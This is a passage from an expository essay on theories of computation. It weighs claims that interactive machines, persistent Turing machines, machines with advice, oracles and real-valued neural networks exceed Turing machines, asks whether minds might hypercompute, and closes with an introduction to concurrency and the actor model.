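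For expressiveness itself, their simplest example is a process that someone uses twice. Suppose that a program receives a number and answers "new" if it has not seen that number before and "seen" if it has. Given 5 and then 5 again, it answers "new" and then "seen". No function from single inputs to outputs describes this behaviour, because a function must give the same value for 5 each time. Yet there is nothing difficult to compute. With x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> for the two inputs and y<sub>1</sub> and y<sub>2</sub> for the answers, the process has the form

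y<sub>1</sub> = f(x<sub>1</sub>)

y<sub>2</sub> = g(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>)

and a Turing machine can compute both f and g. The second answer may depend on the first input if the process keeps a memory between calls. The first answer cannot depend on the second input, which has not yet arrived. An arbitrary function from pairs of inputs to pairs of answers would allow that dependence, so it is too permissive a description, just as a function of single inputs is too restrictive.

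Petters and Jung build more elaborate devices from this simple example. One tracks which questions it receives most often, another can erase its memory, and a third keeps a permanent record from which it can restore an earlier state. A machine that adjusts its answers based on earlier exchanges is already learning, which makes the example more relevant to psychology than it first appears.

A defender of the Turing machine can reply that an ordinary machine will compute the latest answer if the whole history of inputs is written on its tape. Petters and Jung accept that a Turing machine can simulate every elementary step of the processes they describe. They say the difference lies in how the steps are ordered in time and where the data come from. Their description of these processes as "irreducible" to Turing machines is therefore misleading if it suggests that a Turing machine cannot perform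 some step. But the defender's reply works only if someone has the whole history to write down. If the first answer leads a person to ask a different second question, then x<sub>2</sub> depends on y<sub>1</sub>, and nobody can put both questions on the tape before the machine starts. In the 1990s the computer scientist Peter Wegner based a general challenge to the Turing machine as a model of computing on this dependence.

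## Interactive computation and input that arrives while the machine runs

Wegner argued in 1997 that the behaviour of interaction machines cannot be reduced to that of Turing machines. He defined an interaction machine as a Turing machine with added actions for receiving input and sending output while it runs. He accepted that Turing machines can carry out any algorithm, but held that computers also do things that algorithms don't capture.

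His simplest example is a bank account. A request for the balance has the same form every time, but the answer depends on deposits and withdrawals that people make at times the bank's computer cannot predict. If two people use the account from different cash machines, the events may not form a single sequence.

Another of his examples is driving home from work, which Goldin and Wegner (2002) describe in more detail in *Paraconsistency of Interactive Computation*. If a car had to work out all its steering and braking signals before setting off, it would need a map of every pothole and even every grain of sand, because tiny disturbances can grow into large ones. It would also need to know the coming weather and the movements of every pedestrian and driver near its route. Goldin and Wegner say that assuming anyone could compute human actions in advance means accepting fatalism. If the car has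 a camera, it can produce each signal in response to the latest images, and the problem becomes solvable. They conclude that interaction can solve a wider class of problems than algorithms can.

But the two versions of the problem give the car different information. A human driver who had to write down every turn of the wheel before leaving the office would crash too, whatever human brains can compute. The example would show that interaction adds computing power only if the controller calculated something from its images that no Turing machine could calculate from the same images, and nothing about driving home suggests that it does.

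In Wegner's third example, a novice plays chess against two masters at once, with black on one board and white on the other. The novice copies each master's moves onto the other board, so the masters are really playing each other, and the novice either wins one game and loses the other or draws both. A program could do the novice's job with a loop that reads a message and sends it on unchanged. Wegner claimed that even this program has richer behaviour than a Turing machine because it can mimic any Turing machine connected to it, but a telephone cable also meets that standard.

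The chess example also shows that whether a system counts as algorithmic or interactive can depend on where we draw its boundary. The University of Edinburgh's *Feedback on Wegner Paper*, a set of notes for students, makes this point about two agents. If we model both, we have a concurrent system, which even Wegner counted as algorithmic as long as nothing enters from outside. If we treat one of them as part of the environment, the other becomes an interaction machine. Wegner noted that a closed system can have open parts, and compared them to a car engine that behaves unpredictably when someone removes a spark plug. It is hard to see how part of an algorithmic system could gain computing power because someone left the rest out of the description.

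### Persistent Turing machines

The Edinburgh notes also object that Wegner gave neither a formal definition of an interactive system nor a proof that such systems can do more than Turing machines. Dina Goldin, Scott Smolka and others later supplied a definition for machines with a single input stream in *Turing machines, transition systems, and interaction* (2004). Their persistent Turing machine has a read-only input tape, a write-only output tape and a read-write work tape. It carries out an endless series of ordinary Turing machine computations, each of which starts when the machine reads an input and ends when it produces an output. The work tape keeps its contents from one computation to the next.

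Each of these computations is a macrostep, since it may consist of many small steps. In the notation of *Topological Interpretation of Interactive Computation* (2019), a macrostep has roughly the form

w —(i / o)→ w′

where w is the content of the work tape at the start, i is the input, o is the output and w′ is the content of the work tape at the end. The machine's history is an infinite sequence of pairs (i, o), called an interaction stream.

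A telephone answering machine that obeys the commands "record", "play" and "erase" is a persistent Turing machine with very simple macrosteps.

| Work tape before | Input | Output | Work tape after |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | play | no messages | empty |
| empty | record A | done | A |
| A | play | A | A |
| A | record B | done | AB |
| AB | play | AB | AB |
| AB | erase | done | empty |
| empty | play | no messages | empty |

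Although the machine only copies, adds or deletes symbols, the input "play" gets three different outputs in this table, much as the two 5s got different answers in Petters and Jung's example. If the machine cleared its work tape after every macrostep, it would output "no messages" for every "play". Goldin and her colleagues call machines without persistence "amnesic" and prove that they are less expressive than persistent ones.

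In *Persistence as a Form of Interaction*, Goldin and Wegner (1998) also say that persistent Turing machines are more "expressive" than ordinary ones. They take the term from Robin Milner, a founder of the theory of concurrent processes, and use it to describe what an observer can tell apart. An observer who gives a single command to a new answering machine and to a new amnesic one gets the same response from both. The two differ only when the observer records a message and then asks to hear it. This difference does not involve any function that a Turing machine cannot compute.

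*Turing machines, transition systems, and interaction* ends its summary with the hypothesis, modelled on the Church-Turing thesis, that persistent Turing machines capture the intuitive notion of sequential interactive computation. If this is right, every sequential interactive computation is a chain of ordinary Turing computations linked by a memory. This description of interaction is useful and much more modest than Wegner's slogan that interaction is more powerful than algorithms.

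### Infinite streams and finite histories

Wegner's formal argument starts from the difference between a Turing machine's input, which is finite, and an input stream, which may never end. An environment that nobody controls can always extend any finite record of the stream. He added that there are uncountably many infinite streams, even of two symbols, so they cannot all be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. He inferred that nobody can enumerate the computations of an interaction machine, and that no algorithm can express its behaviour.

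The claims about streams are true, but the conclusion does not follow. Suppose we change the parity machine so that it reads a stream of 0s and 1s and outputs, after every symbol, whether the number of 1s so far is even (E) or odd (O). If it receives 1, 1, 0, 1, it outputs O, E, E, O. There are uncountably many possible streams, and the machine handles any of them correctly with only two states. After n symbols it has read one of finitely many possible beginnings (2<sup>n</sup>), and it never has to process an infinite stream as a whole.

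The reasoning about the program that answers "new" or "seen" applies to any deterministic persistent Turing machine. Its latest output depends only on the inputs so far, so an ordinary Turing machine can compute that output from a written history of those inputs. There are only countably many finite histories, and each fits on a tape.

The computer scientists Jan van Leeuwen and Jiří Wiedermann proved a precise version of this point, which Luttik and Yang (2016) set out in *On the Executability of Interactive Computation*. An interactive Turing machine can carry out a rule that turns every infinite input stream into an infinite output stream if and only if some ordinary computable function on finite strings approximates the rule. As the function receives longer initial segments of the input stream, its outputs grow towards the whole output stream. The function must be monotonic, which means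 that a longer input may lengthen the output but never changes a symbol already sent. In the parity example, the input 11 gives OE and the input 110 gives OEE.

Interaction makes some tasks impossible. *On the Power of Interactive Computing* (van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, 2000) describes a machine that must recognise streams containing only finitely many 1s. It must output only 1s if the stream is of this kind, and output a 0 at some point if it is not. It must also keep responding, with a finite delay each time. An environment can make any such machine fail by sending 1s until the machine outputs a 0, and then sending 0s forever. The stream then contains finitely many 1s, but the machine has already rejected it. If the machine never outputs a 0, the environment keeps sending 1s, and the machine wrongly accepts a stream with infinitely many of them.

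This proof holds whether or not the machine is a computer. Even a device with unlimited powers of calculation would fail in the same way, because it must give its answer before the next input arrives, and the environment can choose that input based on the answer.

### Replaying the keystrokes

In *Are there new models of computation* (2007), Paul Cockshott and Greg Michaelson reply to a 2004 paper by Wegner and Eugene Eberbach. They use two constructions to try to show directly that interaction machines are Turing machines.

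The first argument uses the teletypes of Turing's day, which could record keystrokes on paper tape and could also read input from a tape instead of a typist. Suppose someone types to teach a computer that starts with a simple learning program, while the teletype records every keystroke. At the end of the computer's working life, we give the whole tape to a second, identical computer with the same initial program. The second computer passes through the same states and produces the same outputs. Cockshott and Michaelson conclude that the difference between typed and taped input is "essentially trivial", and note that engineers have long used such replays to test systems.

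The second construction starts with an ordinary Turing machine that has separate tapes for input, output and work. When it finishes a calculation, it prints an end marker and goes into its halt state. We now change every rule that leads to the halt state so that it leads to the start state:

(state, symbols read) → (halt, …) becomes (state, symbols read) → (start, …)

The new machine finishes one calculation and immediately starts reading the next input, with its earlier results still on the work tape. An answering machine that carries out one command and stops would become one that carries out commands indefinitely. The result is a persistent Turing machine, but it is also an ordinary Turing machine that never halts.

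The two constructions show that nothing inside a persistent machine is beyond Turing's model. Anyone who hoped that interaction would let a computer calculate new functions from the same information has to explain where the replay fails.

But the constructions don't explain where the input comes from. The altered machine reads more characters from its input tape. If they were all there at the start, nobody is interacting with the machine, and if someone adds them during the run, it is no longer one of Turing's automatic machines. The machine also needs a way to wait for input. When an answering machine has played its messages and nobody has given another command, it reads a blank square, and in Turing's model only the machine itself can write on that square.

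Martin, Magnaudet and Conversy (2022), in *Modelling interactive computing systems*, similarly complain about the whole debate, because a proof that an interactive model is reducible to a Turing machine does not explain how a physical computer interacts. To explain that, we need to know about the computer's mechanisms, such as those that let outside events interrupt a program or make it check repeatedly for new data. *Interactive Small-Step Algorithms I* (2007) also points out that an algorithm can lose its interactive character when a Turing machine simulates it.

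Replay is also limited because a recording cannot adapt to the second computer's answers. If the first computer said that seven eights are fifty-four, and the teacher then typed an explanation of the mistake, that explanation will suit the second computer, which makes the same mistake. But if we improve the second computer's program so that it answers fifty-six, the tape will still play the correction. The tape holds only the teacher's side of one conversation, while a real teacher could have responded to many different answers. Replay therefore reproduces only a past interaction, and only when the second machine behaves exactly like the first.

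Goldin and Wegner say that replacing the car's camera with a videotape of the road will usually give an incorrect solution. Cockshott and Michaelson say that a recording will produce the same outputs. Both are right, but they have different recordings in mind. An identical controller given the images from a past journey will produce the same signals as on that journey, but those signals would not help the car avoid a cyclist who appears today.

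Cockshott and Michaelson concede one practical difference between isolated and interactive machines. They measure the information in a string by the length of the shortest program that prints it, and imagine a computer with a blank disk and a start-up chip that holds 2<sup>19</sup> bits, or about half a million. Without input, the computer can fill a disk far larger than the chip, but by their calculation the disk and the output together never contain more than 2<sup>19</sup> + 1 bits of information. A keyboard or a network connection removes this limit. By the same measure, a thinker cut off from the world would gain hardly any information, however long it thought. This seems to me the best reason for making interaction part of a theory of mind, and it requires no uncomputable functions.

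### What it takes to pass the Turing limit

Cockshott and Michaelson also say they would accept that a new model surpasses Turing's if, for example, its supporters showed that a system based on it could be physically built and could decide a problem that no Turing machine can. Wegner's examples do not meet this standard.

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann agree with Wegner that the standard model doesn't fit modern computing, but they reject his claim that interaction is enough to exceed it. In *Beyond the Turing Limit* (2001), they hold that interaction only extends computation from finite strings to infinite ones, and that to pass the Turing limit, a machine must also run without end and change in ways that no program determines.

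An advice function represents these changes by assigning a string of symbols to each moment of time. A machine can consult the advice for any moment up to the present. The advice is like a series of upgrades in which a technician switches off a personal computer, changes its hardware or software, and switches it on again with its data intact. *The Turing Machine Paradigm in Contemporary Computing* prevents the advice from supplying ready-made answers by requiring that it depend only on the time and that its length grow no faster than some fixed power of the time.

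Their proof that advice adds power uses a version of the halting problem. The input stream lists the descriptions of all Turing machines, from shortest to longest. For each description, the interactive machine must output 1 if the machine described stops when run on its own description, and 0 if it runs forever. No interactive Turing machine can do this without advice. Now suppose that, for each length n, the advice supplies the machine that takes the most steps among all those with descriptions of length n that eventually stop on their own descriptions.

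When the interactive machine receives a description of length n, it looks up the champion for that length. It then simulates the new machine and the champion in turn, one step at a time. If the new machine stops first, the answer is 1. If the champion stops first, the new machine has outlasted every machine of its length that ever stops, so it must run forever and the answer is 0. The champion always stops, so the interactive machine always answers in a finite time. A Turing machine could run both simulations, but it could not compute the list of champions, which comes from outside.

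The upgrades also have to continue forever, because an ordinary Turing machine could do the same job with any finite number of them built in at the start. The series must not follow any computable pattern either, since a machine could then generate its own upgrades.

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen prove that Turing machines with advice are equivalent to several other models, including a model of the Internet in which computers join, leave and change their programs. They conclude that such a network can perform computations that no standard interactive Turing machine can replicate. But they say nobody could use it to solve a particular undecidable problem, because the changes to the network are unpredictable.

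Applying their model to the real Internet requires an assumption about people. The definitions allow uncomputable upgrades, but this does not show that real technicians make uncomputable decisions. If the technicians' minds and everything that affects them are computable, then the whole network is computable too. A philosopher who uses the Internet as evidence that minds exceed Turing machines must therefore first assume that something about people or their surroundings is uncomputable.

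Burgin (2007), in *Superrecursive Features of Interactive Computation*, reaches a similar result by looking for every possible source of the extra power. He finds five: the device itself, the information it starts with, the system it interacts with, the timing of their exchanges, and where they put their data. If all five are computable and a computable process coordinates them, the combined system can do only what a Turing machine can.

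Timing is the least obvious of the five. Burgin imagines two very simple machines that share an output tape, one writing 0s and the other writing 1s. If they keep in step, they produce 101010 and so on. If their relative speeds vary without any rule, they might produce a sequence that no Turing machine can print. Tossing a coin forever would almost certainly produce such a sequence too, but it wouldn't solve a problem, because an uncomputable sequence is useful only if we know what question it answers.

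Wegner continued to defend the stronger claim. In *Computational Completeness of Interaction Machines and Turing Machines*, Wegner, Eberbach and Burgin (2012) extend the definition to machines with many interacting components and prove that these machines can accept any language, meaning any set of strings over a given alphabet. There are too many such sets for each to have its own finite program, so the extra power must come from something like the sources on Burgin's list.

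### Wegner on thinking and Penrose

Wegner thought his thesis also helped to answer whether machines can think. He distinguished two kinds of sceptic. Some, like Searle, say a machine could behave like a thinker without understanding anything. Others, among whom Wegner counted the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, say machines cannot even match the behaviour. An argument about the range of a machine's behaviour can count only against the second view.

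In 1950, Turing proposed judging a machine by whether its typed replies can be told apart from a person's. Wegner compared this test to a closed-book exam. A machine that can search a library or consult an expert during the exam will answer more questions, and he thought working this way was closer to how people solve problems. He found it plausible to equate such problem solving with thinking.

People do look things up and ask for help, but Wegner's chess example counts against his conclusion, because the novice can impress both masters without knowing how to play. Wegner conceded that programs that only relay messages have less "thinking power" than clever algorithms, although he believed they have a greater range of possible behaviour. If so, range of behaviour is a poor measure of thinking, and we still need to know what the machine itself contributes.

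Turing's test was already interactive. The judge reads each reply before choosing the next question, so later inputs depend on earlier outputs. Cockshott and Michaelson point out that Turing nevertheless saw no need for a new class of machine. He described the machine taking the test as a digital computer, in almost the same terms he had used for the human clerk in his 1936 paper.

Penrose argued that human understanding goes beyond what any Turing machine can do, and he looked for the explanation in undiscovered physical laws that are not computable. Wegner agreed that Turing machines cannot model the real world, but he thought that interaction machines can, which would make Penrose's undiscovered laws unnecessary. He believed that interaction can describe the phenomena Penrose cited, including chaos and nondeterminism.

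This reply does not work. If understanding requires an uncomputable process in the brain, an input port will not provide one, since the machine behind the port still follows Turing-computable rules. The uncomputable element could come from the environment, but then some part of the physical world would be uncomputable, which is close to what Penrose believed. Chaos does not help either, because a chaotic system can follow computable equations and still be unpredictable in practice, as tiny errors in measuring its starting point grow quickly. Wegner would have done better to question whether human understanding really exceeds what a Turing machine can do.

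### Giving up complete specifications

Wegner thought that nobody could completely specify an interactive system, and he openly accepted this as a drawback of his model. He thought engineers should instead describe the system's interfaces, meaning the ways particular users deal with it. An airline reservation system, for example, has different interfaces for travel agents, passengers, desk staff and accountants. Engineers can say what each group should be able to do without describing everything the system might do.

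Interaction also makes proofs of correctness more limited. Wegner held that we can often prove that a system can behave correctly in some ways, but generally not that it can't behave incorrectly. He compared this limit to physics, where useful theories describe only some properties of the objects they apply to. He recommended that systems check their results as they run, much as drivers check the road.

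He was mistaken to base this pessimism partly on the uncountable number of streams, because a short proof can cover them all without listing them. The revised parity machine, for example, is correct at the start, when it has seen no 1s and is in its even state. Each 1 changes both the true parity and the machine's state, and each 0 changes neither. The machine is therefore correct after every symbol of every possible stream.

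Goldin and Wegner state a more general principle, that no sound and complete logic can express a system with uncountably many properties. (A logic is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it proves everything true in its domain.) The real numbers are a problem for this principle, because there are uncountably many of them, all different, yet Alfred Tarski found a complete set of axioms for their elementary arithmetic. A complete theory has to settle only the sentences its language can express, and a language with a countable alphabet has only countably many of those. The Edinburgh notes add that computer scientists had already developed formal theories of communicating and non-terminating programs when Wegner wrote, and call his wholesale rejection of formal methods "uninformed".

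Interactive machines still have a real drawback, which is that we don't know what their environment will do. The rules and the sum on the page determine the answer Turing's clerk will reach, but to predict what an interactive machine will do, we also have to make assumptions about the world, which may be false. For example, an engineer might prove that a car will stop in time provided that the vehicle ahead does not brake harder than a certain limit, but the proof doesn't cover what happens if that vehicle hits a wall.

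Wegner wanted to extend this approach to people, who he thought were also better described as collections of interfaces. Someone may behave differently with a child, an employer and a stranger, but a list of these behaviours would leave out the memory that connects them. Similarly, two cash machines show the same balance because both read a single record of the account, but we could describe each machine's interface in full without mentioning that record. A persistent Turing machine at least includes a memory, in the form of its work tape.

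## Whether a mind could compute more than a Turing machine

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's interactive machines can compute more than a Turing machine only when they receive uncomputable advice from outside. Copeland considers whether a mind might contain a source of such advice. In "Narrow versus Wide Mechanism", his chapter in Scheutz's collection, he distinguishes two views of the mind as a machine. Narrow mechanism, as DeJohn and Dietrich quote him, is the view that a Turing machine can simulate the mind. Wide mechanism allows that the mind may be an information-processing machine that no universal Turing machine can mimic. If it is, thinking involves hypercomputation, the computation of functions that no Turing machine can compute.

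A wide mechanist can still be a functionalist. Copeland points out in *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain* that we can describe a hypercomputer without mentioning its hardware, just as we can a Turing machine. But if minds hypercompute, DeJohn and Dietrich's version of computationalism is false.

### Thesis M

Copeland thinks philosophers overlooked wide mechanism because they confused the Church-Turing thesis with a separate claim about machines, which Gandy called thesis M. According to thesis M, a Turing machine can compute anything that any machine can calculate by following a finite program on finite data. An earlier version of Copeland's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the Church-Turing thesis distinguishes two readings of thesis M, one covering every machine we can coherently describe and the other covering only machines that obey the laws of physics.

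If it covers every describable machine, thesis M is false. An accelerating Turing machine is an ordinary Turing machine that takes half as long over each step as over the one before. If its first step takes one second, it can complete infinitely many steps in

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2 seconds

To determine whether another machine ever stops, the accelerating machine writes 0 on a reserved square and then simulates the other machine. If the simulated machine stops, the accelerating machine changes the 0 to a 1. Otherwise the 0 stays. After two seconds the square holds the right answer in either case, which no Turing machine can guarantee.

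Cockshott and Michaelson object that nobody could build this device, because its parts have to exchange signals. If the first step took a microsecond, the forty-third would be too short for light to cross a hydrogen atom. The accelerating machine still refutes the broad reading of thesis M, which includes physically impossible machines, but it is no use as a model of a brain.

Whether thesis M holds for physically possible machines depends on the laws of physics. *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (2026) gives each physical theory its own version of the question, with its own answer. Newtonian mechanics sets no upper limit on the speed of a signal, and Gandy thought thesis M false for some Newtonian machines. He also proved that a Turing machine can calculate the behaviour of any discrete, deterministic device that meets four conditions,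 which include a minimum size for its parts and a maximum speed for its signals. This result does not cover continuous devices or, according to the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a computer proposed by István Németi that would exploit the effect of gravity on time. The entry treats the physical version of thesis M as an open question.

Some critics deny that physics could settle whether a mind can compute more than a Turing machine. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) reports Konstantine Arkoudas's objection that computation involves interpretation, which is not a physical concept. But even if we decide what a device's states stand for, the laws of physics still determine which sequences of states it can go through.

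Copeland's chapter defines the Church-Turing fallacy as the belief that Church's or Turing's work guarantees that, if the mind is a machine, Turing-computable functions are enough for a complete account of cognition. DeJohn and Dietrich accept that this would be a fallacy but say they don't know anyone who commits it, although the encyclopedia author did. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) shows a similar confusion when it says that no proposed hypercomputer has been shown to be physically realizable "due to the Church-Turing thesis", since a thesis about what clerks can calculate does not limit what engineers can build.

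### Oracles and real-valued weights

Turing described a machine more powerful than the Turing machine in his 1938 doctoral thesis. This oracle machine is a Turing machine with an extra basic operation. The machine writes a string on its tape between two marker symbols and enters a special state. A component called the oracle then puts the machine into one of two further states, which stand for 1 and 0, and the program continues from there. The oracle's responses follow a function that no Turing machine can compute. One such function has the value 1 if a given Turing machine stops on a given input, and 0 if it does not.

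This oracle makes Hilbert's problem easy to solve. To find out whether a formula is provable, we describe a machine that lists the provable formulas and stops if it reaches ours. We then use the oracle to determine whether that machine stops. A clerk could carry out every step except the oracle's, so the extra power comes entirely from the oracle. Turing said only that it worked by "unspecified means".

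Turing also wrote that an oracle "cannot be a machine", as Cockshott and Michaelson note. This may be less damaging than it sounds, since he often used "machine" to mean a Turing machine, and by definition no Turing machine computes an uncomputable function. Copeland, in *The Broad Conception of Computation*, adds that Turing's 1936 paper didn't explain how to build its basic operations either. But those operations were reading, writing and moving along a tape, which people knew to be possible because clerks did such things every day, whereas nobody has seen a physical process do what an oracle does.

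In the 1990s the computer scientists Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag studied recurrent neural networks, in which units affect one another through loops of weighted connections. At each step, a unit adds up the values it receives, after multiplying each by the weight of its connection:

x<sub>i</sub>(t+1) = σ(Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>ij</sub>x<sub>j</sub>(t) + b<sub>i</sub>)

Here x<sub>i</sub> is the unit's value, w<sub>ij</sub> is the weight of the connection from unit j, and b<sub>i</sub> stands for any outside input and a constant. The function σ replaces totals below 0 with 0 and totals above 1 with 1.

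*Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) describes how the computational power of a recurrent neural network depends on the numbers it uses. If each unit can only be on or off, the network is equivalent to a finite-state machine. If the weights are fractions, it can compute anything a Turing machine can, because the digits of a single unit's value can represent a whole tape. If the weights can be any real numbers, it can compute more than a Turing machine can.

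A simplified example shows why. Suppose the Turing machines are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the network has a weight r, a binary fraction whose nth digit is 1 if the nth machine stops and 0 if it doesn't. If r begins 0.1011, doubling it gives 1.011, so the first digit is 1. The network subtracts that 1, doubles again and gets 0.11, so the second digit is 0. It can reach any digit this way, using only elementary arithmetic, because the weight already contains the answers. If r were a computable number such as 1/3 or the fractional part of π, the network would have no advantage over a Turing machine. With a suitable weight and enough time, Siegelmann and Sontag's networks can compute any yes-or-no function of finite strings, so the weight determines which uncomputable function a network computes.

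Copeland and Sylvan, in *Beyond the Universal Turing Machine*, describe a case that makes Wegner's claim of greater power true, but only trivially. A machine receives the digits of an uncomputable number one at a time and doubles each digit. No isolated Turing machine can produce the same output, but the uncomputability comes entirely from the input. They conclude more generally that computability is always relative to the basic operations and resources we allow. This is a reasonable way to organise the mathematics, and it means that a claim that brains hypercompute has no content until someone specifies the extra resource they have.

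### How much a slider can store

A real-valued weight would be such a resource if a physical quantity could hold an uncomputable number exactly. Cockshott and Michaelson test this with a slider on a one-metre scale, whose distance x from one end represents a number between 0 and 1. By Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the more exactly the slider has a position, the less exactly it has a speed. If the uncertainty in its position is Δx, the uncertainty in its speed is at least

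Δv = h / (4πmΔx)

where m is the slider's mass and h is Planck's constant. The slider may therefore drift by Δx in a time of

Δx/Δv = 4πm(Δx)<sup>2</sup> / h

To measure the distance, we have to bounce a signal off the slider, which takes at least 2x/c, where c is the speed of light. The measurement must finish before the slider drifts, so

(Δx)<sup>2</sup> > 2xh / (4πmc)

For a one-kilogram slider at the far end of the scale, Δx must be greater than 5.93 × 10<sup>−22</sup> metres, which allows about 70 bits of precision. Each further bit halves Δx and so requires four times the mass. Ten more bits would require a slider of about a thousand tonnes, whereas a Turing machine could store them on ten more squares of tape.

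The one-kilogram slider could store the answers for the first seventy Turing machines in our list, but a Turing machine could store the same seventy digits in its table. Setting the slider correctly would also require already having the answers. A weight in a brain might happen to be uncomputable, since almost all real numbers are, but its digits would then be very unlikely to encode the answer to any question we could state.

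One of Copeland's replies to arguments of this kind is that they treat the two machines unequally. They let a Turing machine read a string of any length without error, so they should allow an analogue machine unlimited precision as well. Both are idealisations, but the analogue machine requires the stronger one. A Turing machine has used only a finite amount of tape at any moment and can get more when needed, whereas the weight r must contain infinitely many correct digits before the network starts.

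Copeland also answers Chalmers's version of the argument, which is that background noise hides all detail beyond some point, so a Turing machine that simulates the system a little more finely than that will do as well as the system itself. Copeland objects that precision might always be finite without having a fixed limit. Each level of precision would then have a Turing machine that matched the system, but there might be no computable way to get from one of these machines to the next. The logic is correct, since every finite stretch of an uncomputable number's digits is computable. But the slider calculation gives a fixed limit for a given mass and length, and a brain has a limited mass and size. A brain's parts are not sliders, though, and the calculation does not prove a limit for every physical store. *On the possible Computational Power of the Human Mind* lists more ordinary limits on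 analogue hardware, such as noise and the need to get rid of heat.

*Super-Turing Computation*, from Siegelmann's laboratory at UMass Amherst, offers another way round the problem. The real number is the probability that a coin lands heads, and the network's units receive only the results of the tosses. The network can still compute more than a Turing machine can, although no unit has to store an exact value. However, it can learn the probability only from the frequency of heads, and each further bit takes about four times as many tosses. The probability must also stay fixed to every digit the network will ever use, so the coin has to be infinitely precise instead of the weight.

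### Could anyone recognise a hypercomputer?

DeJohn and Dietrich argue that no test could tell a hypercomputer from a large Turing machine, even if physics allowed hypercomputers. They imagine finding a machine in the back yard labelled "Super-Turing Machine". A Turing machine could give the same answers in any finite set of tests, because its table could contain them all. Even if God told us the machine was a hypercomputer, we would have to trust Him because we could not test the claim. They conclude that the idea of a hypercomputer has no use in cognitive science.

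Copeland's work suggests two answers. The first is that whether a machine computes a function does not depend on whether an observer can tell. This is right, but DeJohn and Dietrich were asking whether the idea is useful to scientists, who need some way to tell.

His remarks on tables answer this better. Any machine with a fixed, finite number of possible states has a table that a Turing machine could look up. But there might be no way to fill in the table except by running the machine, and the best explanation of its design might still be that, with unlimited resources, it would compute a function that no Turing machine can. We already say that a pocket calculator adds because we understand its circuits, since no finite set of sums could prove it. Evidence for a hypercomputer would likewise have to come mostly from a physical theory of how it worked. Tests would help a little, because if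 the machine in the yard wrongly said that some program never stops, we could catch the error by running the program until it stopped.

DeJohn and Dietrich reply that real minds have limited resources, so it is pointless to ask what they would compute without limits. Yet they take people to be finite-state machines and still describe them in terms of Turing-computable functions, which involves the same idealisation. They can fairly ask what Copeland's idealisation explains about human thought, and so far he has no example.

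### The dispute over Fodor

Copeland's main example of unduly narrowing the options is Fodor's claim that if a mental process can be defined as an operation on symbols, some Turing machine can carry it out. Copeland says this is false, because an oracle machine also operates on symbols and the function its oracle follows is well defined. DeJohn and Dietrich find this reading uncharitable. They say Fodor obviously meant operations a person could do by an effective method with pencil and paper, and with that qualification his claim follows from the Church-Turing thesis.

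They are probably right about what Fodor meant, but the qualification weakens the argument he based on the sentence. He used it to restrict psychologists to proposing mental processes that a Turing machine could in principle carry out. The qualified sentence supports this restriction only if all mental processes are effective in the clerk's sense, which a wide mechanist doubts.

Daniel Dennett gave a reason to accept the restriction. A psychologist must eventually explain intelligence by operations that need no intelligence, and Dennett thought that all such operations would be computable. Copeland answers with an imaginary device that adds two continuous electric charges. The device needs no intelligence, but no Turing machine can add arbitrary real numbers. Copeland acknowledges that actual charge comes in discrete units, so his device shows only that "unintelligent" and "computable" don't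 mean the same thing.

### The evidence about brains

Church and Turing's work therefore leaves room for wide mechanism but gives no reason to believe it. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia entry says it is an open question whether a completed neuroscience will need uncomputable functions. Nobody has identified a human ability that requires one. The proposed hypercomputers depend on some kind of infinity. *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks* (2025) lists several kinds, including infinite memory, infinitely many steps, infinitely small parts and infinitely precise measurement.

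Penrose's argument is the best-known attempt to show that people exceed the limit. He starts from Gödel's proof that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. He argues that if mathematicians knew their own rules to be sound, they could recognise a truth that those rules miss, so they cannot be following a procedure they could know to be sound. They might still follow a computable procedure that they cannot know to be sound, or one that sometimes makes mistakes. Copeland also notes that Penrose admits nearly the same reasoning works against oracle machines, against more powerful machines whose oracles predict the behaviour of the first kind, and so on upwards. If the argument succeeds, these hypercomputers don't explain mathematical understanding either, so it gives wide mechanists little support.

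The case for interactive, concurrent or embodied models does not depend on whether a mind could compute more than a Turing machine. The answering machine needs a memory between commands, but everything it does is computable. Someone who regards continuous bodily movement as an alternative to computation doesn't have to claim that it solves the halting problem. Even if neuroscientists showed that every process in the brain is Turing-computable, a model that received all its input at the start would still leave out how a person threads a needle.

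## Concurrent computation and processes with no common clock

A person threading a needle steadies one hand, moves the other and follows the thread by eye at the same time. A persistent Turing machine can't work this way, because it finishes one computation before it reads the next input. In concurrent computation, several processes overlap in time and affect each other, often with no common clock to determine the order of their steps.

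Concurrency is different from parallel speed-up. Ten processors that share the work of adding a million numbers finish sooner than one processor would, but they get the same sum. A single processor can run concurrent programs by switching between them many times a second. Concurrency also differs from distribution, in which processes run in different places, so messages take time to travel and one process can fail while the others carry on. Interaction, in Wegner's sense, requires something outside the system, whereas a closed concurrent system can still be hard to predict because its parts affect each other.

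For example, suppose two programs pay money into an account that holds 100 euros. One pays in 10 and the other 20, and each reads the balance, works out the new total and writes it back. If one program finishes before the other starts, the account ends up with 130 euros. If both read the balance of 100 before either writes, the account ends up with 110 or 120 euros, depending on which program writes last. A Turing machine could carry out every step of either program. The money disappears because of the order in which the two programs' steps occur, which neither program determines.

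### Actors and process calculi

In 1973, Carl Hewitt, Peter Bishop and Richard Steiger proposed a model of computation in which everything is an actor, a process that responds to messages. According to Hewitt's *Actor Model of Computation* (2010), an actor that receives a message can send messages to other actors, create new actors, and decide how it will handle the next message. It can send messages only to actors whose addresses it has. It may have an address from the start, receive it in a message, or get it by creating the actor itself. As with email, the sender doesn't wait for the recipient, and two messages can arrive in either order.

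An actor that represents a bank account can prevent the lost payment, because other actors cannot access its balance directly and can only send it requests, which it handles one at a time. In Hewitt's example, the account holds 6 euros and receives requests to withdraw 1 euro and 2 euros. It ends up with 3 euros whichever request arrives first. If it held only 2 euros, it would pay the first request and refuse the second, so the order would determine whether it ended up with 1 euro or nothing.

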